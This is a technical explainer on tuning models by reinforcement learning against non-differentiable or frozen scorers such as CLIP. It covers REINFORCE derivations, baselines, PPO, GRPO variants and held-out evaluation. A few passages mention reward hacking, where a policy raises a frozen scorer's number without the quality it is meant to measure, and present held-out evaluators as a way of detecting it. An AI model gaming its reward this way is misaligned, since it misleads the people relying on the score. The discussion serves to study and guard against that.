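# Tuning models by reinforcement learning on non-differentiable rewards, and the reliance on fixed pretrained scorers such as CLIP

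## What is a non-differentiable reward, and why does it matter for tuning a model?

A non-differentiable reward is a score for a model's output that supplies no usable gradient, so the score alone doesn't show how to change the model's parameters to raise it. Many goals for a model are scored this way, such as how many test images a classifier labels correctly, which of two answers a reader judges better, or whether generated code runs. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a model through scored attempts, can still tune the model on these scores. The score often comes from a second neural network that was trained earlier for another purpose and stays fixed while the first one learns. A well-known example is CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI that measures how well a text fits an image.

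In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over its possible outputs. The *reward* is a single number for how good one output is, and the *scorer* is the program or network that supplies it. Jaeger and Geiger (2023) explain in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the loss used in ordinary training has to be differentiable and normally needs a correct answer to compare with, while a reward has neither requirement.

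### What ordinary training relies on

Most neural networks learn from a loss, a number that measures how far an output lies from the right answer. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes a little. Backpropagation computes all the entries by the chain rule, working from the loss to the output y and from there back through the layers to the parameters θ:

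dL/dθ = dL/dy × dy/dθ

Training repeatedly moves each parameter a small step against its entry in the gradient. The two factors are multiplied, so a zero or missing value in either one makes the product unusable for training.

Suppose a classifier assigns a picture of a cat a probability of 0.40 for "cat" and 0.60 for "dog". The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so the loss here is 0.92. A small change in the weights that raises "cat" to 0.41 lowers the loss to 0.89, so the gradient shows how to adjust the weights. Accuracy is 0 both before and after this change, and it stays at 0 until "cat" passes 0.50, when it jumps to 1.

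Accuracy has a derivative almost everywhere, but that derivative is zero. Jaeger and Geiger still count such objectives as non-differentiable because a zero gradient gives the optimiser neither a direction nor a step size. This report uses the term in that looser sense.

The common solution is to train on a differentiable substitute and then report the real metric. This works well for classification, where the substitute is cross-entropy. When Jaeger and Geiger instead trained an image network to predict the accuracy reward for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reached 95.4% validation accuracy, compared with 95.1% for cross-entropy. That difference is too small to conclude much from. Reinforcement learning becomes interesting for tasks that have no substitute as good as cross-entropy.

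### Where the gradient is lost

Some rewards are non-differentiable because of how the score is computed. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an image generator to draw signs with a given text on them. An optical character recognition (OCR) program reads the sign, and the reward is max(1 − N_e/N_ref, 0), where N_e is the number of single-letter edits between the text it read and the target, and N_ref is the length of the target. If the sign should read OPEN and the program reads OPFN, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the pixels shift slightly, the program still reads OPFN, so the reward doesn't change. The reward is even coarser in *NeuroMAS* (2026), where code that must pass unit tests scores 0 or 1. Execution speed has no formula to differentiate, because it depends on the hardware.

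With enough effort, a non-differentiable reward can sometimes be replaced by a differentiable approximation. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) rewarded an image generator for producing images with small JPEG files, a goal that is hard to express in a prompt because captions rarely mention file size. Standard JPEG software does not provide a gradient, but *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used a differentiable version of the compression and penalised the squared distance between an image and its compressed copy. Simple images lose little detail when compressed, so this penalty generally favours images with small files, although it measures compression error rather than file size.

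Whether a reward from an object detector is differentiable also depends on how the reward is computed from the detector's output. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists rewards from detection models among those that can't be differentiated directly, which is right for a reward that counts whole objects, because the counting step isn't differentiable. But Clark and colleagues used a detector as a differentiable reward by summing its confidence scores and box areas.

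A person's click is even harder to get a gradient from than any of these. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) wanted a language model at Meta to write ads that more people would click on. They first trained a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts human preferences or quality, on past pairs of ads that differed only in their text and had different click-through rates. They then tuned the language model on the reward model's scores. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, click-through rates were 6.7% higher than with a model that only imitated curated ads. The reward model is differentiable, unlike a click, but gradients could not pass from it to the language model because an ad is a string of discrete words.

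In a language model, sampling breaks the chain of derivatives from the reward back to the model's parameters. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, draws one, and repeats. Suppose "dog" has probability 0.60 and is drawn. If a small change in the parameters raises that probability to 0.61, the word in the output is still "dog", and a scorer that receives only the word returns the same score, however smooth the scorer is. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) notes that a reward model is differentiable with respect to its input embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens inside the network, but the tokens themselves are discrete.

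Some image generators produce tokens too, and *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) compares ways around the break for them:

- REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient estimator, raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward and so needs no gradient through the sample or the scorer. It is unbiased but very noisy when an output has hundreds of tokens.
- Gumbel-Softmax replaces the hard draw with a randomised soft one, which brings both bias and noise.
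- Soft embeddings feed the scorer the probability-weighted average of all the token vectors. This gives a smooth path, at the price of scoring a blend that corresponds to no actual token.

The paper prefers the soft embedding, mainly because its one-step generators put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, which keeps the blended embedding close to that of a real token. A model that spreads its probability over more tokens would not have this advantage.

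Other scorers do have a gradient, but the person tuning the model can't access it. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on factual questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The reward is 1 if GPT-4o marks the answer correct and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o's weights are not public, and a call to it returns text. The slide-making system in *Learning to Present* (2026) combines similar calls with rule checks on the slides' HTML code, and its judge gives slightly different scores to the same slides from one call to the next.

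A reward model's size can also prevent backpropagation through it, just as secrecy can. HPSv2, a reward model for images, is a fine-tuned version of a large CLIP network. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its weights take 1.25 GB, and backpropagation multiplies the memory needed, so training a video generator through it can be impractical even on a subset of the frames. Backpropagation through a large model is still possible with enough memory, and *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) does it with a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text. It asks the model whether a video matches its prompt and uses the log-probability of the answer as the reward. To save memory, it follows the gradient through only the last few steps of the video's generation.

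Reinforcement learning is also not the only option when a scorer is a black box. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) estimates the missing gradient by scoring slightly perturbed copies of an output and comparing the results. On an aesthetic score whose gradient can be computed, the estimate worked, but less efficiently than the exact gradient.

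### CLIP and CLIPScore

Many image scorers derive from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, which they found on the internet with 500,000 search queries. One network turns an image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector of the same length, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together.

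Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This gives an N × N grid in which N entries belong to true pairs and N² − N to false ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives more than a billion entries. The loss multiplies the similarities by a learned scale and treats each row as a classification problem, where the task is to pick an image's own text out of all the texts in the batch. It treats each column as the reverse problem of picking the image for a text. The final loss is the average of the two cross-entropies. Researchers call this loss *contrastive* because it only requires an image and its text to match better than the alternatives in the batch,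 which means it does not directly penalise bad grammar.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the trained networks into a measure of caption quality that needs no human-written captions for comparison. With c the vector of the caption and v the vector of the image,

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

A photograph of a dog on a beach might have a cosine of 0.32 with the caption "a dog runs along the sand", which gives a score of 2.5 × 0.32 = 0.80. If the caption "a plate of pasta" has a cosine of 0.06, its score is 0.15. The factor of 2.5 makes scores easier to read by stretching the cosines that Hessel and colleagues saw, which ran from about 0 to about 0.4, over the range from 0 to 1. The formula is flat below zero, which would matter for training if negative cosines occurred, but they never observed one.

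### One scorer, two situations

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, and its score is differentiable with respect to the pixels of an image, though the literature is loose about this. *Test-Time Adaptation with CLIP Reward for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses REINFORCE and gives as the reason that the reward function is "non-differentiable". REINFORCE is a sensible choice there, but the reason is that the models' outputs are sampled captions, class names and retrieved items. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho and colleagues, 2022), which trained a caption writer on CLIPScore, also used REINFORCE, and it needed a method of that kind because the words of a caption are sampled.

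Images are different because the usual generators, diffusion models, start from random noise and remove it in steps. During training, the procedure adds a known amount of noise to a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. To make a new image, the sampler runs the network on pure noise, subtracts part of the noise it predicts, and repeats this on the result until a clean picture remains. Clark and colleagues used 50 steps in their experiments. Flow-matching models, a close relative used in newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, instead predict a velocity, the direction in which to push the noisy image at each moment. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed representation, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

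Each of these operations is arithmetic on continuous numbers, so a tiny change in the parameters slightly changes the pixels and CLIP's score. Reward-gradient methods can therefore backpropagate from the score, through CLIP itself, to the parameters.

| Output of the policy | Scorer | Does a gradient reach the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Caption, sampled word by word | CLIP | No: the draw of each word breaks the chain |
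| Image from a diffusion model | CLIP | Yes, at some cost in memory |
| Image from a diffusion model | OCR and edit distance | No: the error count moves in jumps |
| Image from a diffusion model | JPEG file size | No, though a differentiable stand-in exists |
| Written answer | GPT-4o as judge | No: discrete words, and no access to the weights |

Even when a reward is differentiable, its gradient may be a poor guide. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) warns that raw reward derivatives can point towards reward hacking, meaning a higher score without the quality the score is meant to measure.

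### Frozen scorers and held-out evaluators

A *frozen scorer* is one whose parameters do not change while the policy trains against it, though they may have been trained beforehand. In one variant, Cho and colleagues first adapted CLIP's text network to recognise bad grammar, then froze the result before training the caption writer. Freezing is convenient, but any mistake in the scorer remains throughout training, and any update may lead the policy to exploit it.

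For that reason, careful researchers also report results on a *held-out evaluator*, a measure of quality that the policy did not train on. In *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) used several methods to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, a reward model of human preferences between images. One method, DRaFT-LV, raised PickScore from 21.5 to 23.4 on test prompts, but the held-out CLIPScore fell by about 5%. Their own method reached almost the same PickScore while CLIPScore rose slightly, a difference that PickScore alone would not have revealed.

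A held-out scorer can still be closely related to the one used in training. PickScore is a CLIP-based network, so CLIPScore may make some of the same errors. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) has a similar arrangement for text. Some of its training runs use GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and the evaluator is GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family and a stronger grader.

### Three families of reward

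Some rewards measure task performance, such as accuracy, passed tests, correct object counts or legible text, using a rule that defines success. Others reflect human preference, expressed in comparisons, ratings or clicks, usually through a reward model. Similarity scores such as CLIPScore measure how well two things match, without a task-specific rule or human judgement of the output.

These categories of reward overlap. The OCR reward resembles a pure measurement but depends on a pretrained text-recognition model, and *TextPecker* (2026) reports that such models silently correct malformed letters and so score the image too high. The aesthetic score that Black and colleagues used is a linear model on top of CLIP's image vectors, fitted to 176,000 human ratings, so it is a preference reward that gets all its information about the picture from a similarity network. Jiang and colleagues place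 their click-based reward somewhere between human feedback and automatic verification.

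## How does REINFORCE get a gradient from a score that has none?

REINFORCE differentiates the model's probabilities instead of the score. The probability of sampling a given caption changes smoothly with the model's parameters, even though the sampled caption doesn't, so the average score over all possible captions changes smoothly too. REINFORCE estimates the gradient of that average from a few samples and their scores. Williams (1992) named the method and proved that this estimate is correct on average in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

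### The derivation

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ produces the output y, and let R(y) be the reward for y. Both also depend on the prompt or image, which the notation leaves out. Training should raise the expected reward, the average of all rewards weighted by their probabilities:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y)

A given caption gets the same score whatever the parameters are, so R(y) acts as a constant when we differentiate with respect to θ:

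∇J(θ) = Σ_y R(y) ∇π_θ(y)

This expression already contains no derivative of the reward, but the sum is far too long to compute. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), who trained caption writers in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used a vocabulary of 10,096 words, which allows about 10^40 captions of ten words. Sampling can estimate such a sum, but only if each term contains π_θ(y) as a factor, because the sum is then an average over the policy's own outputs. The derivative of a logarithm supplies this factor. By the chain rule ∇log π_θ(y) = ∇π_θ(y) / π_θ(y), and therefore

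∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

Substituting this into the sum gives the log-derivative identity, where E stands for the average over outputs sampled from the policy:

∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

The right-hand side gives the training step. The policy produces an output, the scorer returns a score, backpropagation computes the gradient of the output's log-probability, and the optimiser moves the parameters along that gradient multiplied by the score. In code, this looks like supervised training on the model's own output, with each example weighted by its reward.

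The scorer can be anything that returns a number, including a person. The policy must give its output a probability that varies smoothly with the parameters, because backpropagation has to compute ∇log π_θ(y). Jaeger and Geiger point out that these probabilities must sum to one. Raising one then lowers the others, whereas a network with unrestricted outputs could push them all towards infinity whenever rewards are positive.

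The log-probability of a caption is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so every word receives the same reward, including a bad word in a good caption. Williams found the method "generally very slow even when it succeeds", and slower still when one reward covered many steps. Image generators that work by denoising can use the same identity by treating each denoising step as one action.

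Williams wrote the update for a single weight w as

Δw = α (r − b) ∂log π/∂w

where α is the learning rate, r is the reward and b is a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the reward. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for this formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". He proved that if all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals α times the gradient of the expected reward. He did not prove that training converges, and in simulations it tended to settle in local optima.

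### Three captions

Suppose a policy can give an image only three captions. It computes a number for each, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scorer gives the captions 0.60, 0.80 and 0.50. The expected reward is

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.64

With so few captions, the exact gradient is easy to compute. For a softmax, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to logit i is the probability of caption i times its reward minus the expected reward, or 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.64) = −0.020 for the first logit, 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048 for the second and 0.2 × (−0.14) = −0.028 for the third. Caption 2 should become more likely and the other two less likely.

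REINFORCE estimates the gradient from only the caption it samples. For a sampled caption k, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to logit i is 1 − p_i if i = k and −p_i otherwise. Sampling caption 1 gives derivatives of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, and multiplying them by the reward of 0.60 gives 0.30, −0.18 and −0.12. This update makes caption 1 more likely even though its score is below average, and the first entry has the wrong sign and fifteen times the correct magnitude.

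| Sampled caption | Probability | Reward | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with baseline 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30, −0.18, −0.12 | −0.020, 0.012, 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.80 | −0.40, 0.56, −0.16 | −0.080, 0.112, −0.032 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.25, −0.15, 0.40 | 0.070, 0.042, −0.112 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.64 | −0.020, 0.048, −0.028 | −0.020, 0.048, −0.028 |

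Both columns of estimates average to the exact gradient, but the estimates without a baseline are much noisier. On the first logit, the variance is about 0.105 without a baseline and 0.0027 with one, a factor of 39. Reducing the standard error to 0.020, the size of the true value, takes about 260 samples without a baseline and about 7 with one.

All three rewards are positive, so without a baseline every sampled caption becomes more likely, and only the relative sizes of the updates favour caption 2. Williams described the result as a biased random walk. It usually drifts towards the better output, but it can get stuck on a worse one, because a policy that always produces the same output no longer samples the alternatives.

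### Why a baseline adds no bias

The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. Subtracting b changes the expected gradient by −E[b ∇log π_θ(y)], so the baseline is harmless if this term is zero. If b does not depend on the sampled output, it moves outside the sum:

E[b ∇log π_θ(y)] = b Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) = b ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to one for every setting of the parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt, the current parameters or other samples, but not on the output whose reward it adjusts. A baseline equal to that output's reward, for instance, would make every update zero.

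The expected reward is a natural baseline, but it does not quite minimise variance. The optimal baseline weights each reward by the squared derivative of its log-probability, and can differ between parameters. In the example it is 0.64 for the first logit, 0.73 for the second and 0.54 for the third. Williams noted that this baseline is harder to estimate than the expected reward, and that it sped up learning only slightly in early simulations by Peter Dayan.

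### Where the baseline comes from

The expected reward is unknown in practice, so training has to approximate it. The table compares the common approximations on the three captions. It assumes that the running mean over all images is 0.75, which is too high for this image.

| Baseline | Value here | Variance on the first logit | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.105 | None |
| Running mean of all rewards | 0.75 | 0.0057 | Almost none |
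| Score of the greedy caption | 0.60 | 0.0031 | One more caption to generate and score |
| Mean of three other samples | Varies around 0.64 | 0.0037 | Three more captions, which also train the policy |
| Learned critic | 0.64 if perfect | 0.0027 at best | A second network to train |

Subtracting a running mean of the rewards removes most of the noise with almost no extra computation, but it doesn't account for differences in difficulty between prompts. On an easy image, nearly every caption scores above the mean and becomes more likely, and on a hard image nearly every caption becomes less likely, whether or not it was good for that image.

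Rennie and colleagues used the score of the greedy caption, which the model writes by choosing the most probable word at each step, as the baseline. Only samples that score higher become more likely. The model would also produce the greedy caption in use, so training directly targets its performance there. Their reward was CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption's word sequences with those of human captions. On the test server of MSCOCO, a standard captioning dataset, their method raised the best published CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. In a closer comparison, a captioner trained only on cross-entropy scored 90.9, an earlier REINFORCE method with a learned baseline scored 104.9, and theirs scored 106.3. Most of the gain over cross-entropy therefore came from training on the metric, and only a little from the new baseline.

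The greedy score did not remain the best choice for long. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced it with the mean score of the other captions sampled for the same image and obtained better captions at no extra cost. Language-model researchers know this leave-one-out baseline as RLOO. For k samples with rewards r_1, ..., r_k, the advantage of sample i is

A_i = r_i − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j

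A sample's baseline never includes its own reward, so the proof above applies and the estimate is unbiased. Each sample contributes to the policy update and to the other samples' baselines.

A learned *critic*, or value network, predicts the expected reward from the prompt and often also from the words written so far. It needs only one sample per prompt, which helps when sampling or scoring takes a lot of compute. But according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, the critic is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the finished answer receives a score.

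A critic used only as a baseline adds no bias, but many implementations also replace part of the observed reward with the critic's predictions. This reduces the noise further but brings the critic's errors into the gradient. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) varied the weight given to these predictions while tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences. The model reached a lower reward as the weight increased, and the version that used only observed rewards did best.

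### PPO: using a sample more than once

REINFORCE discards its samples after one update, because the identity holds only for outputs from the current policy. This is wasteful when generating and scoring are slow. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, takes several steps on each batch. It corrects for the changed policy with the importance ratio

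ρ(θ) = π_θ(y) / π_old(y)

where π_old is the policy that produced the sample. Averaging ρA over samples from the old policy gives Σ_y π_old(y) × (π_θ(y)/π_old(y)) × A(y) = Σ_y π_θ(y) A(y), which is the average advantage under the new policy. Before the first step the two policies are equal, so ρ is 1 and its gradient is ∇log π_θ(y), exactly as in REINFORCE.

The correction becomes unreliable as the policies move apart. If each of ten words becomes 20% more likely, the ratio for the whole caption is 1.2^10, or about 6.2, and a few samples can then dominate the batch. PPO uses a separate ratio for each word and also limits how much a change in the ratio can pay off. It maximises the average of

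min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint, and ε is typically 0.2.

Caption 2 had probability 0.30 and an advantage of 0.16. If an update raises its probability to 0.45, the ratio is 1.5, so the unclipped term is 0.24 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.16 = 0.192. The minimum is 0.192, which stays constant as the probability rises further, so this sample no longer contributes a gradient. Caption 3 had probability 0.20 and an advantage of −0.14. If an update wrongly raises its probability to 0.30, the ratio is again 1.5, and the terms are −0.21 and −0.168. The minimum is now the unclipped term, whose gradient still pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore stops a sample from pushing a probability further in the direction its advantage favors once the ratio passes the limit, but still lets it correct a move in the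 wrong direction. Clipping does not strictly bound the change, since other samples can still move the same probabilities.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robots, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Repeated steps without clipping averaged −0.39, mainly because one robot did much worse than random. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while penalising distance from the old policy instead averaged 0.74 at best.

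These policies were small networks that started from random weights, and a pretrained language model behaves differently. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and that removing it slightly improved the reward. They attribute this to pretraining, which leaves most of the probability on a few sensible tokens and keeps updates small. They also compared methods on a summarisation task, using GPT-4 to judge each model's answers against reference answers. The win rates were 77.9% for RLOO with four samples per prompt, 70.7% for REINFORCE with a running mean, and 67.6% for PPO.

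On dialogue with the Llama model, RLOO's lead over PPO grew to 64.1% against 32.0%. The PPO model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of PPO. The summarisation result is better evidence. It suggests that PPO's extra components are hard to justify when training starts from a strong model and uses fresh samples. Clipping is easier to justify when the trainer reuses each batch many times or learns from outdated samples.

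### GRPO: the group as the baseline

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped ratio and drops the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of G outputs, scores them, and computes

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G)) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)

Every token of output i then gets the advantage A_i. For one prompt, the objective is

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min(ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

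where |o_i| is the length of output i in tokens and ρ_{i,t} is the ratio for its token t. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose the captioner draws four captions and gets caption 1 twice and captions 2 and 3 once each. The rewards are 0.60, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.109. The advantages are −0.23 for each copy of caption 1, 1.61 for caption 2 and −1.15 for caption 3.

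The group mean includes the output's own reward, which violates an assumption of the proof above. But r_i minus the group mean is exactly (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage, so before the division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient still points in the right direction and is only a little too short. It has 75% of the correct length with G = 4 and 98% with the 64 outputs per question in *DeepSeekMath*.

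Much of GRPO's appeal is that it saves memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts three copies of a language model for PPO (the policy, the reference model for the KL penalty and the value network) and two for GRPO, not including the reward model. However, GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt. GRPO removes the value network but still needs a source of scores, which in *DeepSeekMath* was a trained reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) mixes up these two networks when it describes GRPO as a method that does not require an estimated reward model.

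*DeepSeekMath* also made only one update per batch of samples, so the ratio was 1 at each update and clipping had no effect. The method amounted to REINFORCE with a group baseline, rescaled advantages and a KL penalty. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the starting model on every benchmark tested, and solved 51.7% of MATH, a set of competition problems.

### What the newer variants change

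Most of the recent variants adjust the two divisions in GRPO's formula. Dividing by |o_i|, the answer's length in tokens, spreads its advantage over those tokens, so each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one. A model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. The variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

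Dividing by the standard deviation shifts weight towards lopsided prompts, but contested prompts keep the larger share. Suppose a group has eight answers with rewards of 0 or 1. If seven are right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by it triples the advantages. If four are right, it is 0.5, and the advantages only double. The absolute advantages then add up to 5.3 in the seven-to-one group and 8 in the even group, compared with 1.75 and 4 without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that GRPO gives its largest advantages to almost-decided prompts and very little to contested ones. This is partly true for individual answers, since the lone wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, compared with ±1 in the even group, but it is not true for whole groups.

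If all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, this happens two times out of three. DAPO, another variant, removes these groups from the batch. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the remaining groups give biased estimates of the advantage. At a success rate of 5%, a remaining group of eight has at least one right answer, so its mean reward is at least 0.125 and a right answer's advantage is at most 0.875 before scaling, although its true advantage is 0.95. The paper proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. The error comes from considering only the remaining groups. Averaged over all groups, including those with zero advantages, the version without this division still gives (G − 1)/G of the exact gradient,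 where G is the group size.

These methods also differ in which function of the success rate they maximise. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. REINFORCE maximises p. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups and no clipping is equivalent to RLOO on the transformed reward 2 arcsin √p. MaxRL, a likelihood-based method that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, maximises log p. Each method multiplies the gradient of p by the derivative of its function.

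| Method | What it maximises per prompt | Factor at p = 0.1 | Factor at p = 0.5 | Factor at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO, Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

The choice between them is therefore largely about which prompts to emphasize. MaxRL gives the most weight to prompts that the policy rarely solves. This is attractive when the scorer is reliable, but risky when it sometimes passes wrong answers, because on a prompt the policy cannot solve, those false passes are the only successes and receive a large weight.

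MaxRL samples N answers per prompt, gives each correct one the weight 1/p̂, where p̂ is the fraction that were correct, and ignores the rest. This gives the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers, which is ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct answers. With N = 1 it reduces to REINFORCE. A related method, TailRL, handles rewards between 0 and 1 by training on the outputs that score above a threshold and averaging over all thresholds.

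Song and colleagues use this likelihood form to merge the stages of language-model training. Pretraining text, demonstrations and the model's own successful outputs enter the same loss with different weights. In a controlled test with a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles, mixing the sources gave higher accuracy than training on them one after another with the same total compute. Both approaches used MaxRL, so the result supports mixing the data but does not show whether MaxRL is better than GRPO or plain REINFORCE.

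### Other methods that need only scores

*Reward-weighted regression* turns the rewards into weights for supervised training. It samples outputs and fits the policy to the distribution

q(y) = π_old(y) R(y) / J

For the three captions, q is 0.469, 0.375 and 0.156, and a policy that matches it has an expected reward of 0.659 instead of 0.64. Regression's first gradient step is the REINFORCE step divided by 0.64. The methods differ after that because regression keeps a fixed target, which it can fit for many steps without importance ratios. This is convenient when an ordinary supervised trainer is already in place, or when the samples come from an old log or another model. However, the rewards must not be negative, and adding a constant to all of them changes the target. Adding 10, for example, changes it to 0.498, 0.305 and 0.197, which is almost the current policy, while REINFORCE with a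 baseline is unaffected. Weights of the form exp(R/τ) remove both problems but add a temperature τ to tune.

*Best-of-n filtering* is even simpler. It samples n outputs and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest score. In the example, the best of two samples is caption 2 with probability 0.51, caption 1 with 0.45 and caption 3 with 0.04, for an average reward of 0.698. This is a bigger step than reward weighting takes, but because the filter uses only the ranking, the winner gets full weight even if it scored only slightly higher, and how far the others fell below it makes no difference.

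Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with RAFT, a filtering method that draws new samples as the policy changes. On average across three combinations of model and dataset, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons with two samples per prompt and 61.9% with four, while RAFT won 56.1% and 59.5%. When they added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance fell much more than RLOO's, since noise can easily change which sample ranks first. Filtering is still a reasonable first attempt when the scorer is reliable and simplicity matters. It works better with fresh samples. In *DeepSeekMath*, fine-tuning on correct answers from the current policy at first matched fine-tuning on those from the starting model, then clearly overtook it.

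*Evolution strategies* add the randomness to the parameters instead of the outputs. They score n copies of the model, each with its parameters shifted by Gaussian noise σε_i, and estimate the gradient as

(1/(nσ)) Σ_i R(θ + σε_i) ε_i

This is the log-derivative identity again, with the parameter vector as the sampled output. Williams had already derived the factor it needs for a Gaussian, (y − μ)/σ², which equals ε/σ here. The method needs neither backpropagation nor output probabilities, so it suits models that are not differentiable or that give only one deterministic answer. However, a single score has to guide the change in every parameter at once. In 2023 Jaeger and Geiger judged that derivative-free methods typically do not scale well to deep networks.

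*Value learning* trains a network Q to predict the reward of each possible output, then picks the output with the highest prediction. Jaeger and Geiger did this in their CIFAR-10 experiment, where the network predicted the accuracy reward of each of ten classes. Comparing predictions for every output is impractical when there are 10^40 possible captions. For continuous outputs, such as the forces on a robot's joints, a second network can learn to produce the best output by following the gradient of Q, which serves as a differentiable substitute for the reward.

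The main advantage of value learning is that it can keep learning from old samples, so it suits problems where each trial takes a lot of resources and the networks are small, as in robot control. Jaeger and Geiger report that it often works poorly with very deep networks. It is also biased, because some predictions are too high by chance and picking the highest one favours those errors.

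## How can validation accuracy and other task metrics serve as the reward?

A policy-gradient method needs only one number per output, so a metric already used to evaluate a model can also train it. A program computes the reward by comparing the policy's output with a known answer, such as a set of labels, captions written by people, or the specification behind a suite of tests. These rewards depend on people to supply the answers or write the checker, but not on a pretrained network to judge quality.

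### Accuracy as the reward in architecture search

Validation accuracy is the share of correct predictions on labelled examples that a network did not train on. It describes a whole trained network, so a policy that earns it as a reward has to produce networks. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, built such a policy. Their *controller* is a small recurrent network that writes tokens one at a time, as a language model does. The tokens describe an image classifier layer by layer: the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters, and which earlier layers feed into this one. Each reward takes four steps:

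1. The controller samples a description, and the system builds that network with random weights.
2. The network trains for 50 epochs, or passes, over 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.
3. The system measures accuracy on 5,000 other images and takes the highest value from the last five epochs.
4. The cube of that value is the reward. REINFORCE uses it to update the controller, with a moving average of earlier results as the baseline.

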